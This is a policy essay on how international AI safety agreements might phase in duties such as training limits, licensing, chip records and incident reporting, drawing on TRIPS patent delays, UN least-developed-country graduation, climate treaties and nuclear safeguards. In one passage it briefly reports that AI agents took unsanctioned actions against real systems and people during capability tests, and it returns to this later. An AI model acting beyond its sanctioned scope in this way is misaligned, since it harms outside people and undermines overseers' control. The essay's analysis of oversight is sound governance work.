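When a country delays patents on a medicine, much of the patent holder's loss is money that stays with patients or goes to a local manufacturer. The loss cannot exceed what the company would have earned in that country during the delay, both sides can estimate it in advance, and it stops growing once patents apply. Patents also apply only in the country that grants them. A manufacturer in a country without drug patents could not lawfully sell its copies where a patent was in force, so the patent holder kept its revenue in its main markets.

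Some of the loss is not a transfer, because lower expected revenue can discourage research, and a later patent law cannot make up for the medicines that were not developed as a result. This effect was probably small for the poorest countries, whose markets were too small to influence many research decisions, but it may have mattered more for a country as large as India.

The harm from a delayed AI safety rule is much harder to confine. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) argue for such agreements partly because AI-related harms cross borders. The harms can also be hard to reverse. If someone publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept this about models whose weights are already public. They would not try to stop people from using such models, only from training them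 much further.

Harm can also begin before a developer releases a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. People near the developer or far away may therefore need protection while a model is still in the laboratory, though these events are not evidence that a catastrophe was close.

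Governments also have less reason to end a delay early when the delayed duty concerns safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) treats AI safety as something that benefits everyone, including those who do nothing to provide it. A government that licenses developers pays for the licensing office but receives only a small share of the protection, so it is tempted to leave the work to others, and a transition period lets it do so lawfully.

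Even the rule that TRIPS never postponed, that a state must treat foreign companies no worse than its own, would have awkward effects in an AI agreement. A state given extra time to comply would have to let every foreign developer use its exemption.

### The objection that most AI rules concern local harm

A lagging state could reply that most AI regulation has nothing to do with catastrophes. A diagnostic tool that misses tumours harms the patients of the hospital that bought it, and loan software that rejects applicants unfairly harms people where the bank operates. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) leave such matters to each country. They sort AI systems into four tiers by risk to global public safety and let governments decide whether to regulate the lowest tier.

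The objection is largely right about existing laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the European Union. Their prohibitions address uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. Most duties fall on organisations that deploy or buy AI, online platforms, and companies that a sectoral regulator already supervises. Outside the EU, none requires developers to have their models evaluated. A lagging state that copied its neighbours' AI laws would mostly adopt rules about local harm.

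Delaying such rules is about as tolerable as delaying patents, and in one respect safer, because the people harmed by a late product rule mostly live in the country that postponed it. Their government therefore has a reason to act before the deadline. Different starting dates also have little effect on the underlying model. The same mapping paper cites an argument that companies can comply with AI law market by market, selling an identical model everywhere and changing only the documentation. On this view, Kenya could introduce its documentation rules five years after Japan without making anyone in Japan less safe. The argument does not extend to frontier models, where a regulator may require changes to the model itself.

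Some harms that look local also depend on how the model was trained. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children, for example, depends on its training data and safety training. If it can, people may misuse it anywhere it is available, and a product rule in one country will not protect children in another. The drafter therefore has to consider whether a delay in one country exposes people elsewhere, separately from how serious the harm is.

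### A test for each delay

A simple formula makes the comparison easier:

Expected harm from a delay = (a + r) × T × q × L

- *a* is the amount of covered activity that the state's own developers carry out each year, such as the number of training runs above the threshold.
- *r* is the covered activity that would move there each year because of the delay.
- *T* is the length of the delay in years.
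- *q* is the chance that one such activity causes serious harm that the duty would have prevented.
- *L* is the size of that harm.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country with no frontier developers asks for five years before it must license training runs. It has no activity of its own, so *a* = 0. The negotiators guess that foreign companies would move one covered run there every two years to avoid licensing at home, so *r* = 0.5. They estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unlicensed run causes a disaster that licensing would have prevented, and they put the damage at $2 trillion. The expected harm is (0 + 0.5) × 5 × 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $5 billion.

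If a licensing office costs $20 million a year, the delay saves the country $100 million and costs the world fifty times as much. The two amounts would be equal if *r* were 0.01, or one relocated run every hundred years. If *r* is zero, the delay causes no expected harm. A country's lack of AI companies is therefore a poor reason to exempt it unless the agreement also keeps foreign developers from moving in.

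The value of *a* depends heavily on the agreement's threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a university with sixteen H100s could reach the lowest threshold in less than a day but would need about twenty years to reach the highest.

Both *a* and *r* can also rise during the delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put the fastest construction of a frontier data centre at about four months, and the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt centre at twelve. A country that could not host a frontier run when it signed might therefore be able to do so a year later. Better algorithms have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls to a third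 every year. If this continued for five years, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^22, which sixteen H100s could perform in a month. Drafters should therefore not assume that a country will stay harmless throughout its delay, although the trend may slow down and today's dangerous model may be less dangerous once others have built defences against it.

The formula uses the same value of *q* for every run, which probably understates the risk of relocated runs. A company that moves abroad to avoid licensing may well be one that could not have obtained a licence, in which case it is more likely to cause harm than an ordinary developer in the same country. A more careful version would give the two groups separate values of *q*.

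Nobody knows the values of *q* and *L*. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest thought it less likely. Somebody who expects extinction will reject almost any delay on training limits, whereas a sceptic may accept several years. The formula is useful for comparing duties and for checking whether a proposed delay is safe only on the assumption that no company would move, but it will not settle this argument.

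It also leaves out what happens if the parties refuse a delay. A state that stays outside the agreement in effect has an unlimited delay, which is usually worse than a five-year one, though this depends on who gets chips. Scher and colleagues would normally approve chip sales between parties and deny sales to everyone else. Under those rules, a member with a five-year exemption and free access to chips could host more unlicensed training than an outsider without that access. Parties should therefore avoid combining a delay on training or licensing duties with unsupervised access to large numbers of chips.

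### Applying the test duty by duty

Most safety duties combine a rule with an institution that administers it. A state with little AI activity can usually follow the rule at little expense, but the institution takes money, staff and time. Separating the two gives the following result.

| Duty | What should apply at once | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | The limit itself, for every developer on the territory | Nothing |
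| Licensing | No covered training without a licence that the parties recognise | The state's own licensing authority |
| Chip records | Large clusters, and new chips as they arrive | Small clusters that already exist |
| Security of model weights | Protection wherever anyone stores or runs a covered model | The state's own security auditors |
| Incident reports | A contact point and the reporting of serious incidents | Systematic collection of lesser incidents |
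| Model testing | No release without a test that the parties recognise | The state's own evaluators and laboratories |
| Rules on deployed products | Only those aimed at harm that starts in the model | Nearly everything else |

**Training limits** are the clearest case of a duty that cannot wait. The possible harm is greatest here, and a training run is much shorter than any delay negotiators would discuss. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would pass their proposed limit of 10^24 operations in less than twelve days, and that 10,000 would pass it in little more than one. Frontier runs are much larger, but several could still be completed one after another during a five-year exemption.

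TRIPS gave developing countries their longest delay on the rule that cost them most. Applying the same method to AI would give states that hope to build frontier models their longest delay on training limits, which are the most dangerous duty to postpone. The parties will have to compensate these states in another way, such as with supervised computing time.

**Licensing** is similar, except that a lagging state may have nobody able to judge an application. It can still apply the rule by relying on an outside authority. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an international agency that would issue licences and carry out audits directly in countries with no accredited body. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the training facility and approve in writing any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. This would spare a poor country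 the cost of a licensing office, but two foreign governments could veto research on its territory. A state that finds this unacceptable could forbid all covered training until it has its own authority, and would lose little by doing so because it has no frontier developers.

The approval rule needs care when the licensing body is new and short of staff. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries another version of the same draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Under that version, a run may go ahead if the international agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can ask for more time. An overworked agency could therefore let a dangerous run through without reviewing it. Requiring an explicit answer before a run starts would be safer.

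**Chip records** prevent no harm by themselves, but the other duties are hard to enforce without them. If chips enter a country unrecorded during a delay, inspectors may not be able to find them later. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. That wide range suggests how hard it is to reconstruct such records afterwards. A state should therefore record large clusters and new imports from the start and admit foreign inspectors to check them, which requires little expertise from the state itself.

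Duties covering small existing clusters are better candidates for delay. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s from satellite images, power use and other signs, even if the host government cannot. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. Finding clusters of that size depends on local sales records, interviews and police work, which a weak administration will be slow to organise. A cluster of 100 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^24 operations, which leaves some time to find it, though better algorithms will make small clusters more dangerous every year.

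**Security of model weights** concerns more countries than training does. To serve customers in Africa or South-East Asia quickly, a company may run its model in a nearby data centre, which then holds a copy of the weights. The host country then has covered activity even if nobody has trained a frontier model there. A thief needs only one copy, and Scholefield and colleagues warn that attackers could remove the model's safety filters or train it for more dangerous purposes. Because the loss would be permanent, this duty should apply from the day covered weights first enter the country.

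The developer can carry most of the burden of security audits. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce these audits soon, because other high-risk industries already undergo them, and would let accredited private firms carry them out. If the country has no qualified auditor, the developer can hire one from abroad or store its model weights in another country. Storing the weights abroad may slow service for local customers, but this is a modest drawback.

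**Incident reports** require little work at first and more later. They mainly benefit other countries, which can check for the same fault before it harms them, so five years without reports would hurt everyone else. The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The database misses incidents that nobody made public, but judging by these totals, most lagging states would probably have few serious incidents to report. One official with a secure line could handle them.

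A complete reporting system is much harder to build. The mapping paper cites a comparison of the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier models, which found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report. If experienced regulators have not solved these problems, it is reasonable to give a new regulator several years.

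Whether **model testing** can wait depends on whether a state can rely on results from elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues expect that national AI safety institutes will have to recognise one another's results, because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. They also mention a proposal for regional institutes to serve states without their own. A ban on releasing untested frontier models can therefore apply everywhere from the start, while a poor state takes years to train its own evaluators.

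Rushing to build a testing laboratory might even do harm. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a hurriedly built laboratory would add only a little protection. And if agents misbehaved towards outside systems during tests by some of the most experienced organisations in the field, beginners could have worse accidents. New laboratories could start with less capable models, or send staff to work in an established one.

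**Rules on deployed products** can mostly wait, for the reasons given above. They make up a large part of what governments mean by AI regulation, so deferring them would still be a substantial concession to a lagging state. A ministry that did not have to write rules for medical software, recruitment tools and chatbots in the first few years could assign its few specialists to chip records and incident reports.

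### What the published drafts delay

The three drafts with the most detail on safety duties vary those duties by the size of a chip cluster, the purpose or risk of an AI system, and the order in which states join. None of them gives a state more time because it is poor or has weak regulators.

Scher and colleagues give every party 120 days to find all its clusters of more than 16 H100s, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. Their appendix sets a timetable by size, with authorities monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would continue for up to two years. The same timetable would apply in Norway and Sierra Leone, although the two countries differ greatly in how easily they could meet it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging gives states more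 opportunity to hide chips, which is a good reason to start with the clusters that are hardest to hide.

The agreement's exemptions depend on the activity. Its technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations in any country. Only financial contributions vary by state. In the main draft, only members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, pay for the regular budget. In the version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, all parties pay on a scale derived from the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum. That version also requires every party to create or empower an agency to police banned research, and sets no later deadline for poorer states.

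Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would require developers above a computing threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management, and would let safety institutes demand a pause. They include no transition periods and even refuse to exempt an international research laboratory, although several other proposals contain such an exemption. They rely mainly on trade and shared benefits to attract states. But the institutes would also set and revise the threshold, so a country without an institute might have to obey a limit it had no part in choosing.

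Cass-Beggs and colleagues come closest to a phased arrangement. A core group of states could adopt their safety protocol first, with the rest of the world following, and an agency would help countries that lack a licensing body. Latecomers would have time before joining, but the duties would apply as soon as they joined. Until then the protocol would not bind them, so companies could use the interval much as they would use a long exemption.

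The drafts understandably don't provide for delays, because they start from the danger, and a dangerous training run is just as dangerous in a poor country. The test supports this approach for training limits, but gives much less support to a uniform deadline for small clusters, which Scher and colleagues themselves expect to take longer to find. Under their 120-day article, a government with a handful of trained officials could be in breach in the fifth month because it had overlooked a university's 20 chips. Writing the two-year timetable for such clusters into the article itself, for states that need it, would reduce safety only a little and make real violations easier to distinguish from slow administration.

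## Choosing which states qualify, and when they cease to

An agreement that gives some states two years to find small clusters, or several years to train evaluators, needs a rule for deciding which states qualify. Negotiators of other agreements have let states classify themselves, used an outside body's list, considered each state's past responsibility and present means, or measured how much of the regulated activity each state has. Under all four methods, adding states to the lenient category has been easier than removing them.

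### States that classify themselves

The WTO has no definition of a developing country. A member announces that it is one, and about two thirds of members have done so. Other members can object when it claims a particular concession, but they cannot reclassify it. Under TRIPS, a country could likewise get four more years to comply than rich members had by calling itself developing.

Letting WTO members declare themselves developing countries spares negotiators an argument over criteria, and it did little harm in TRIPS because the delay for developing countries ended on fixed dates. It causes more trouble when a concession has no end date. Singapore, South Korea and Qatar have all claimed the status, though they are richer than some members that do not. In 2019 the United States proposed to withhold special treatment in future negotiations from any member that belonged to the OECD or the G20,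 that the World Bank classed as high-income, or that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of world trade in goods. The WTO decides by consensus, so members that stood to lose could block the proposal, and it was not adopted. Brazil, South Korea and Singapore did say that they would not seek special treatment in future negotiations, and China followed in September 2025, but all four kept their developing-country status.

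WTO members have also tried voluntary restraint within TRIPS. When they relaxed the rules on compulsory licences for COVID-19 vaccines in 2022, they made every developing country eligible and encouraged those that could already make the vaccines to opt out. China had announced beforehand that it would not use the relaxed rules, but it gave up little by doing so because it had its own vaccines.

Self-declaration in an AI agreement would let China, India and the United Arab Emirates claim lighter duties. Some might decline, but those with the most to gain from an exemption would be the least likely to do so. Self-declaration is acceptable for rules on deployed products, where a delay does little harm abroad.

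### The UN list of least developed countries

TRIPS grants its longest delays to countries on the UN's list of least developed countries (LDCs). The Committee for Development Policy, a panel of independent experts that advises the UN, reviews the list every three years against three criteria. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2023) and the United Nations' *Identification of Eligible Countries* give the thresholds for the 2024 review.

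| Criterion | What it measures | To enter | To leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gross national income per person | $1,088 or below | $1,306 or above |
| Human assets index | Health and education | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | Exposure to shocks, such as unstable exports and natural disasters | 36 or above | 32 or below |

A country has to meet all three entry thresholds to join the list, and it can refuse, as Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe have done. It qualifies for graduation, the UN's term for leaving, when it passes two of the three exit thresholds at two reviews in a row. It can also qualify on income alone if its income is high enough. The gap between the entry and exit thresholds keeps a country close to the line from moving in and out, but Timor-Leste and Zambia once met the exit criteria and no longer did by the 2024 review,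 according to the UN Committee for Development Policy (2024). After the committee recommends graduation, the UN's Economic and Social Council considers the recommendation and the General Assembly sets a date, normally several years ahead.

The advantage of this method is that a state cannot put itself on the list. Few people dispute that the countries on it are poor, which probably made long delays easier for rich WTO members to accept. But countries leave the list slowly. Only nine have done so since the UN created the category in 1971, and 43 remain, according to the WTO (2026).

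### Bangladesh's postponed exit

Bangladesh joined the UN's list of least developed countries in 1975 and met all three exit criteria in 2018 and again in 2021. It was on course to leave in 2024, but the General Assembly gave it two more years because of the pandemic, which moved the date to 24 November 2026. In the 2024 review, its income was $2,684 per person, more than twice the exit threshold, and its human assets score was 77.5, above the required 66, according to the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA, 2025). *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* (2026), by the consultancy LightCastle Partners, gives newer figures from the UN experts: an income of $2,921 against an updated threshold of $1,346, and a vulnerability score of 23.7, under the limit of 32.

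Bangladesh's new government asked for a three-year extension on 18 February 2026, the day after it took office. The country's growth had slowed, almost a third of its bank loans were not being repaid, and ten days after the request a war in Iran began to threaten its gas supply. The government cited nine shocks, but the committee had already considered four of them in 2024, including the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and had decided that they did not justify an extension.

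The committee found that Bangladesh exceeded all three thresholds "by a significant margin" and faced a "very low risk" of falling below them soon, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh's LDC graduation likely to be deferred* (2026). It accepted that more time would be appropriate if the government made significant progress on domestic reforms, but it did not support the full three years. It called a shorter extension "more conducive for a sustainable graduation", partly because staying on the list would prolong the country's dependence on trade preferences, according to The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026). Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms* reports that people involved in the process expected one or two years.

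The General Assembly granted Bangladesh all three years on 29 October. bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026) reports that Uruguay introduced the resolution for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and the Assembly adopted it by voice vote. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, chaired the session as that year's Assembly president. France, Canada and the European Union spoke in favour while urging Bangladesh to continue its reforms, and nobody objected. An objection would have offended Bangladesh and its allies and gained the objector very little.

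The same resolution gave Nepal the same extension. Nepal was a more borderline case. UN DESA's *Country profile* (2025) puts its income in the 2024 review at $1,300, six dollars below the exit threshold, and it met the other two criteria for graduation. The committee wanted any extension tied to "a clear and time-bound plan", according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*. In The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal reports its unreadiness to graduate from least developed country club* (2026), a former trade secretary, Rabi Shankar Sainju, said that Nepal had wasted the extra time it received after the pandemic. The same article cites an International Labour Organization estimate that Nepal could lose around 132,000 jobs within five years if it graduated in 2026.

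Deferral is not automatic, since Laos had the same exit date and left on schedule. Its government had treated graduation as a national priority since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026), and presented it as a milestone. In *United Nations Least Developed Country Category*, Chowdhury (2026) had predicted in September that Laos would very probably get an extension too. He also thought the same argument might apply to every country due to leave, including Cambodia and Senegal in 2029, which remains a reasonable worry.

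The new date for Bangladesh may not be final either. LightCastle Partners reports that the committee has said it will not support another extension, but Bangladesh would face no formal penalty for failing to carry out the reforms. A government can also take its request straight to the General Assembly. Angola did so after oil prices fell and got its extension with Portugal's help, according to Prothom Alo.

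### What the date decides for medicine patents

WTO members allow LDCs to withhold patents on medicines until January 2033 and to postpone most other TRIPS duties until July 2034. The Daily Star's *How to keep cancer drugs affordable after LDC graduation* explains that both delays end early for a country that leaves the UN list. Bangladesh's 2023 patent law therefore excludes medicines only while the country's exemption lasts. When the General Assembly postponed Bangladesh's exit from the list, it also postponed the date on which the country has to start granting patents on new drugs, from November 2026 to November 2029.

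In practice Bangladesh may have longer. WTO members decided in 2024 to show "due restraint" in bringing disputes against a country for three years after it leaves the list. RAPID's *LDC Graduation and Bangladesh's Pharmaceutical Industry* (2024), a policy brief from a research organisation in Dhaka, concluded that with an exit in 2026 Bangladesh could technically have gone without drug patents until November 2029. By the same reasoning, it can now do so until November 2032, about five weeks before the delay for medicines runs out for all LDCs. Due restraint is weaker protection than a legal exemption, because a member could still bring a case.

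The effect on prices will probably be modest. In 2022 the Bangladeshi patent office abolished the "mailbox" in which it had stored applications for drug patents since 2008, and discarded the applications. Bangladesh would have had to honour any resulting patents after graduation, and RAPID estimate that these could have tripled the prices of some cancer drugs and raised those of certain skin treatments up to twentyfold. Medicines invented before Bangladesh leaves the list will also not count as new under the 2023 law, so nobody can patent them there afterwards. The extension therefore permanently frees drugs invented between 2026 and 2029 from patents in Bangladesh. This will benefit patients, but a similar extension in an AI agreement would be worrying, because a model trained during the extra years would still exist when they ended.

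The General Assembly reset a deadline in patent law largely because of gas supplies, weak banks and the loss of duty-free access for clothing exports. If an AI agreement used the LDC list, the Assembly could likewise extend a country's exemption from licensing because its garment factories were struggling, and the agreement's parties would have no separate say.

### Past responsibility and present means

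Climate negotiators based their categories on a principle in the 1992 UN climate convention, which calls on states to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, all states share the problem, but those that caused more of it and have more money should do more. An annex to the convention lists the states with heavier duties, mainly those that were OECD members at the time and the countries of the former Soviet bloc.

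The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for the countries on such a list. These industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level, on average, over 2008 to 2012, while developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would exempt developing countries from new commitments, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China still had no target when it became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006. South Korea had no target either, although it had joined the OECD in 1996.

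The drafters listed countries by name, though they could have written a test that countries would pass or fail as their circumstances changed. The list was hard to change, even for a country that wanted more duties. Belarus asked for a target, and the parties adopted the necessary amendment in 2006, but too few ratified it for it to take effect. Turkey, which was on the list because it belonged to the OECD, spent most of a decade persuading the others that it should not have to finance poorer states.

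The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every party to submit a pledge but lets each government decide what to promise, and each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last. This brought in China, India and nearly every other country, but the pledges have been too small to meet the agreement's temperature goals. Self-set pledges are unsuitable for limits on AI training. A weak climate pledge makes the problem somewhat worse, but a single dangerous training run in a country that had promised little could undo the restraint of all the others.

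The Paris Agreement's approach to reporting is more useful. A developing country that lacks the capacity to follow a reporting rule may apply a looser version, and it decides for itself whether it needs to. But it must identify the rule, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when it will have it. The same arrangement would suit collecting reports of less serious AI incidents, since other parties could see each gap and ask about it.

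Past responsibility is a less convincing basis for AI duties than for climate duties. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so countries that industrialised early caused much of today's warming. An old training run adds to future danger mainly through published research and model weights, and a newcomer's first large run may well be riskier than an experienced developer's tenth. Responsibility and wealth are better grounds for deciding who pays than for deciding who must follow the safety rules. The United States and China, whose companies earn the most from frontier AI, have a strong obligation to finance inspectors and evaluators elsewhere, but that obligation does not make unlicensed training safer in a country that starts later.

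### The nuclear exemption for small quantities

Nuclear safeguards offer the best precedent for sorting states by how much of the regulated activity they conduct. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Many of these states have almost no material to check, so from the early 1970s the agency offered them a small quantities protocol. It suspended most inspection duties as long as a state had no nuclear material in a reactor or similar facility and stayed below certain limits, including one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium, and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

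This made sense for a country like Fiji. But the protocol also suspended the state's duty to give the agency an opening inventory and the agency's ordinary right to inspect. The exemption therefore removed the means of checking whether a state qualified for it, and the agency had to take the government's word that it held less than the limit. A state building its first reactor also did not have to provide the reactor's design until six months before nuclear material arrived.

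In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors decided that this was a weakness and changed the standard text. Under the new text, states have to submit an inventory and report plans for a facility as soon as they decide to build one, and inspectors can visit. A state with an existing or planned facility does not qualify. But each government with an old protocol had to agree to the change, and more than a dozen still had not almost twenty years later.

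The Board approved Saudi Arabia's protocol in June 2005, three months before adopting the stricter text, although American, European and Australian diplomats had asked the Saudi government to accept inspections anyway. The agreement took effect in 2009. The exemption attracted little attention while the country had almost no nuclear programme. Then Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would develop a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did, and satellite photographs in 2019 showed a small research reactor nearing completion in Riyadh. The agency repeatedly asked the government to give up the old protocol. The government announced in 2023 that it would, and the protocol ended on 31 December 2024. No public evidence suggests that Saudi Arabia abused the exemption, but for almost sixteen years the agency had no ordinary right to check.

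An AI agreement could copy the basic idea, since a state with hardly any chips can host little dangerous training. It should also copy the 2005 corrections, so that an exempt state still declares its chips, announces new data centres at the planning stage and admits inspectors. The parties should be able to tighten the terms for every exempt state by majority vote, without each one's consent.

The AI version is harder to maintain because developers learn to do more with the same chips every year, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1974.

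### Why income is a poor measure for AI

The United Arab Emirates has an average income similar to that of western Europe, and in 2025 it announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Suppose a similar state has a regulator with thirty staff who have never inspected a data centre. An income test would give the state no extra time to meet any of its obligations. That is the right result for training limits and chip records, but it makes little sense to expect the state to have a working licensing authority as soon as Norway does, because even in a rich state inspectors need time to gain experience. The state would do better to pay for foreign inspectors for a few years.

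An income test fails more dangerously in a poor country that hosts foreign-owned chips. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, companies, most of them Chinese, moved many of their machines to Ethiopia, an LDC, to use its cheap hydropower. Those machines cannot train AI models, but an AI company could move chips there for the same reason and would then benefit from the longest delay an income test allows.

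Even a very large data centre might not lift the country out of the exempt category. The UN measures gross *national* income, which leaves out profits that foreign owners earn in a country. Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre in a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,000. The centre earns $2 billion a year, of which $100 million stays in the country as wages, taxes and payments for electricity. National income rises by $5 per person, or 0.5 per cent. The country would still be poor enough to enter the LDC list while hosting some of the most valuable computing equipment in the world.

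Income is still useful for deciding who should receive free help and who should pay for it.

### Computing power, developers and regulators as thresholds

Three measures come closer to what an AI agreement needs, and governments or companies could manipulate all of them.

| Threshold | Who would qualify | How to game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power on the territory | States with few advanced chips | Split chips among owners or neighbouring states; leave some undeclared | Count every owner's chips together; check imports and electricity use |
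| Resident frontier developers | Nearly every state except the United States and China | Register the company in one country and train in another | Apply duties wherever the training takes place |
| Regulatory capacity | States without a working authority | Keep the authority weak | Use outside assessments; refuse more time to a government that turns down help |

A threshold based on computing power follows the risk most closely, but it has to be low. On the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips, a thousand of them could complete a run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in under four months. A hundred would need about three years. If runs of that size are the concern, exempting states with fewer than a thousand H100s would be too generous, but exempting those with fewer than a hundred would be fairly safe at first. However, if the computation needed for the same result kept falling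 by two-thirds each year, a hundred chips could do equivalent work in about four months two years later. A technical body would therefore have to review the threshold every year, and if the trend continued, the threshold might eventually fall so low that hardly any state with a university would qualify for the exemption.

The threshold should measure processing power, because a limit on the number of chips would reward states for buying newer ones. It also has to apply to the country's total, because if it applied to each owner separately, a company could stay under it by setting up ten subsidiaries with 90 chips each. Companies could also split a training run between neighbouring exempt states over a fast connection, though the run would be slower, so inspectors should be able to add up one customer's computing use across several exempt states.

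Resident developers are easier to identify, since few companies train frontier models. But a threshold based on them would exempt Japan, Britain and the European Union, and a developer could rent chips in any of them. It would also encourage companies to move their legal headquarters to an exempt state and leave their engineers where they were. A state's lack of developers should therefore affect only its duties to supervise resident companies, such as reviewing their internal safety procedures.

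Regulatory capacity is the most relevant measure for deciding which states need more time, but it is also the easiest for a government to keep low on purpose, for example by not funding the regulator. A government that wants to appear ready so that it can receive chips can also pass an impressive law and hire nobody to enforce it. Outside assessment helps with both problems. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee aviation safety and publishes the results. Its audits cover states' laws, whether they have trained inspectors, and whether they resolve the problems those inspectors find. An AI body could do something similar once there are enough national regulators to compare.

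No single threshold works for every duty, because the delays serve different purposes. A state's computing power should determine whether it gets a delay on duties such as keeping chip records for small clusters, because such a delay is safe only if the state has few chips. Regulatory capacity should determine how long a state may rely on foreign evaluators and licensing officers. A poor state with a foreign data centre would then have to enforce licensing at once but could let others do the technical work. Its low income would entitle it to this help free of charge.

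### Ending eligibility in time

Bangladesh is now due to leave the LDC list eleven years after it first met the criteria. An AI agreement has to end exemptions faster, because companies can build large data centres within months. Its drafters should make exemptions end automatically at an early event, such as a building permit or an order for chips that would take the state over the threshold. The host government would report the event, exporting countries would report the sale, and the relevant duties would apply before the chips were switched on. A state could challenge the figures afterwards, but the duties would stay in force during the challenge.

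Governments will resist such a rule if they lose a great deal at once on leaving the category. Bangladesh stands to lose much more than its freedom from drug patents. LightCastle Partners cite UN modelling in which its exports fall by 28 per cent if the European Union replaces its duty-free access with the standard preferences for developing countries. Countries due to leave the category have long sought an easier transition. Thrasher recounts in *Why Bangladesh’s Burgeoning Pharmaceutical Sector is on a Collision Course* that the LDCs asked the WTO in October 2020 to let recent graduates keep the TRIPS flexibilities as well. The extension that members agreed the following year covered only countries still on the list.

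An AI agreement can reduce this resistance by separating its benefits from its exemptions. A state that passed the threshold for computing power would have to meet the stricter duties but would keep its promised computing time, training and money, at least for several years. Its government would have less reason to hide chips or lobby for a deferral.

A state should be able to regain the exemption if a data centre closes, but more slowly than it lost it. For example, it could lose the exemption when it passes the equivalent of 100 H100s and regain it only after inspectors have found fewer than 50 for a full year. The gap between the thresholds would keep states under the stricter duties for longer, because restoring the exemption too early could let unlicensed training resume. The UN also sets different thresholds for entering and leaving the LDC list, but that gap keeps countries in the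 more lenient category for longer.

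## Setting the length of the delay

Once the parties have agreed which states may delay which duties, they have to decide when each delay ends. The TRIPS negotiators wrote calendar dates into the agreement. WTO members have not changed the dates for developing countries, but they have postponed those for least developed countries five times, counting the separate deadline for medicines.

| Deadline | Who had to comply, and with what | Source of the date |
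|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | All members, with the non-discrimination rules; rich members, with everything | TRIPS, Article 65 |
| January 2000 | Developing countries, with most other rules | TRIPS, Article 65 |
| January 2005 | Developing countries, with product patents in newly covered fields | TRIPS, Article 65 |
| January 2006 | LDCs, with most rules | TRIPS, Article 66 |
| July 2013 | LDCs, with the same rules | Extension of November 2005 |
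| July 2021 | LDCs, with the same rules | Extension of June 2013 |
| July 2034 | LDCs, with the same rules | Extension of June 2021 |
| January 2016 | LDCs, with patents and test-data protection for medicines | Doha Declaration of 2001 |
| January 2033 | LDCs, with the same rules on medicines | Extension of November 2015 |

### Why only some of the dates moved

Negotiators settled the original dates in 1990 and 1991. *Transitional Periods*, a handbook chapter from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes the bargaining draft by draft. Developing countries wanted at least ten years, while the United States wanted countries to honour a foreign patent from the day its home country granted it. The December 1990 draft left the numbers blank, and negotiators filled them in a year later. They also added the five extra years for product patents, which ended on the same day as the rich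 countries' textile quotas because the two sides had linked the concessions.

An earlier draft would have counted each country's delay from the day the agreement took effect there. The final text counts it from 1995 for everyone, so a developing country that joined after January 2005 got no delay on product patents. An AI agreement should also use a common start date. If each country's delay began when it joined, a government could wait until a foreign company had built a large data centre on its territory, then join and still have several years before the obligations applied.

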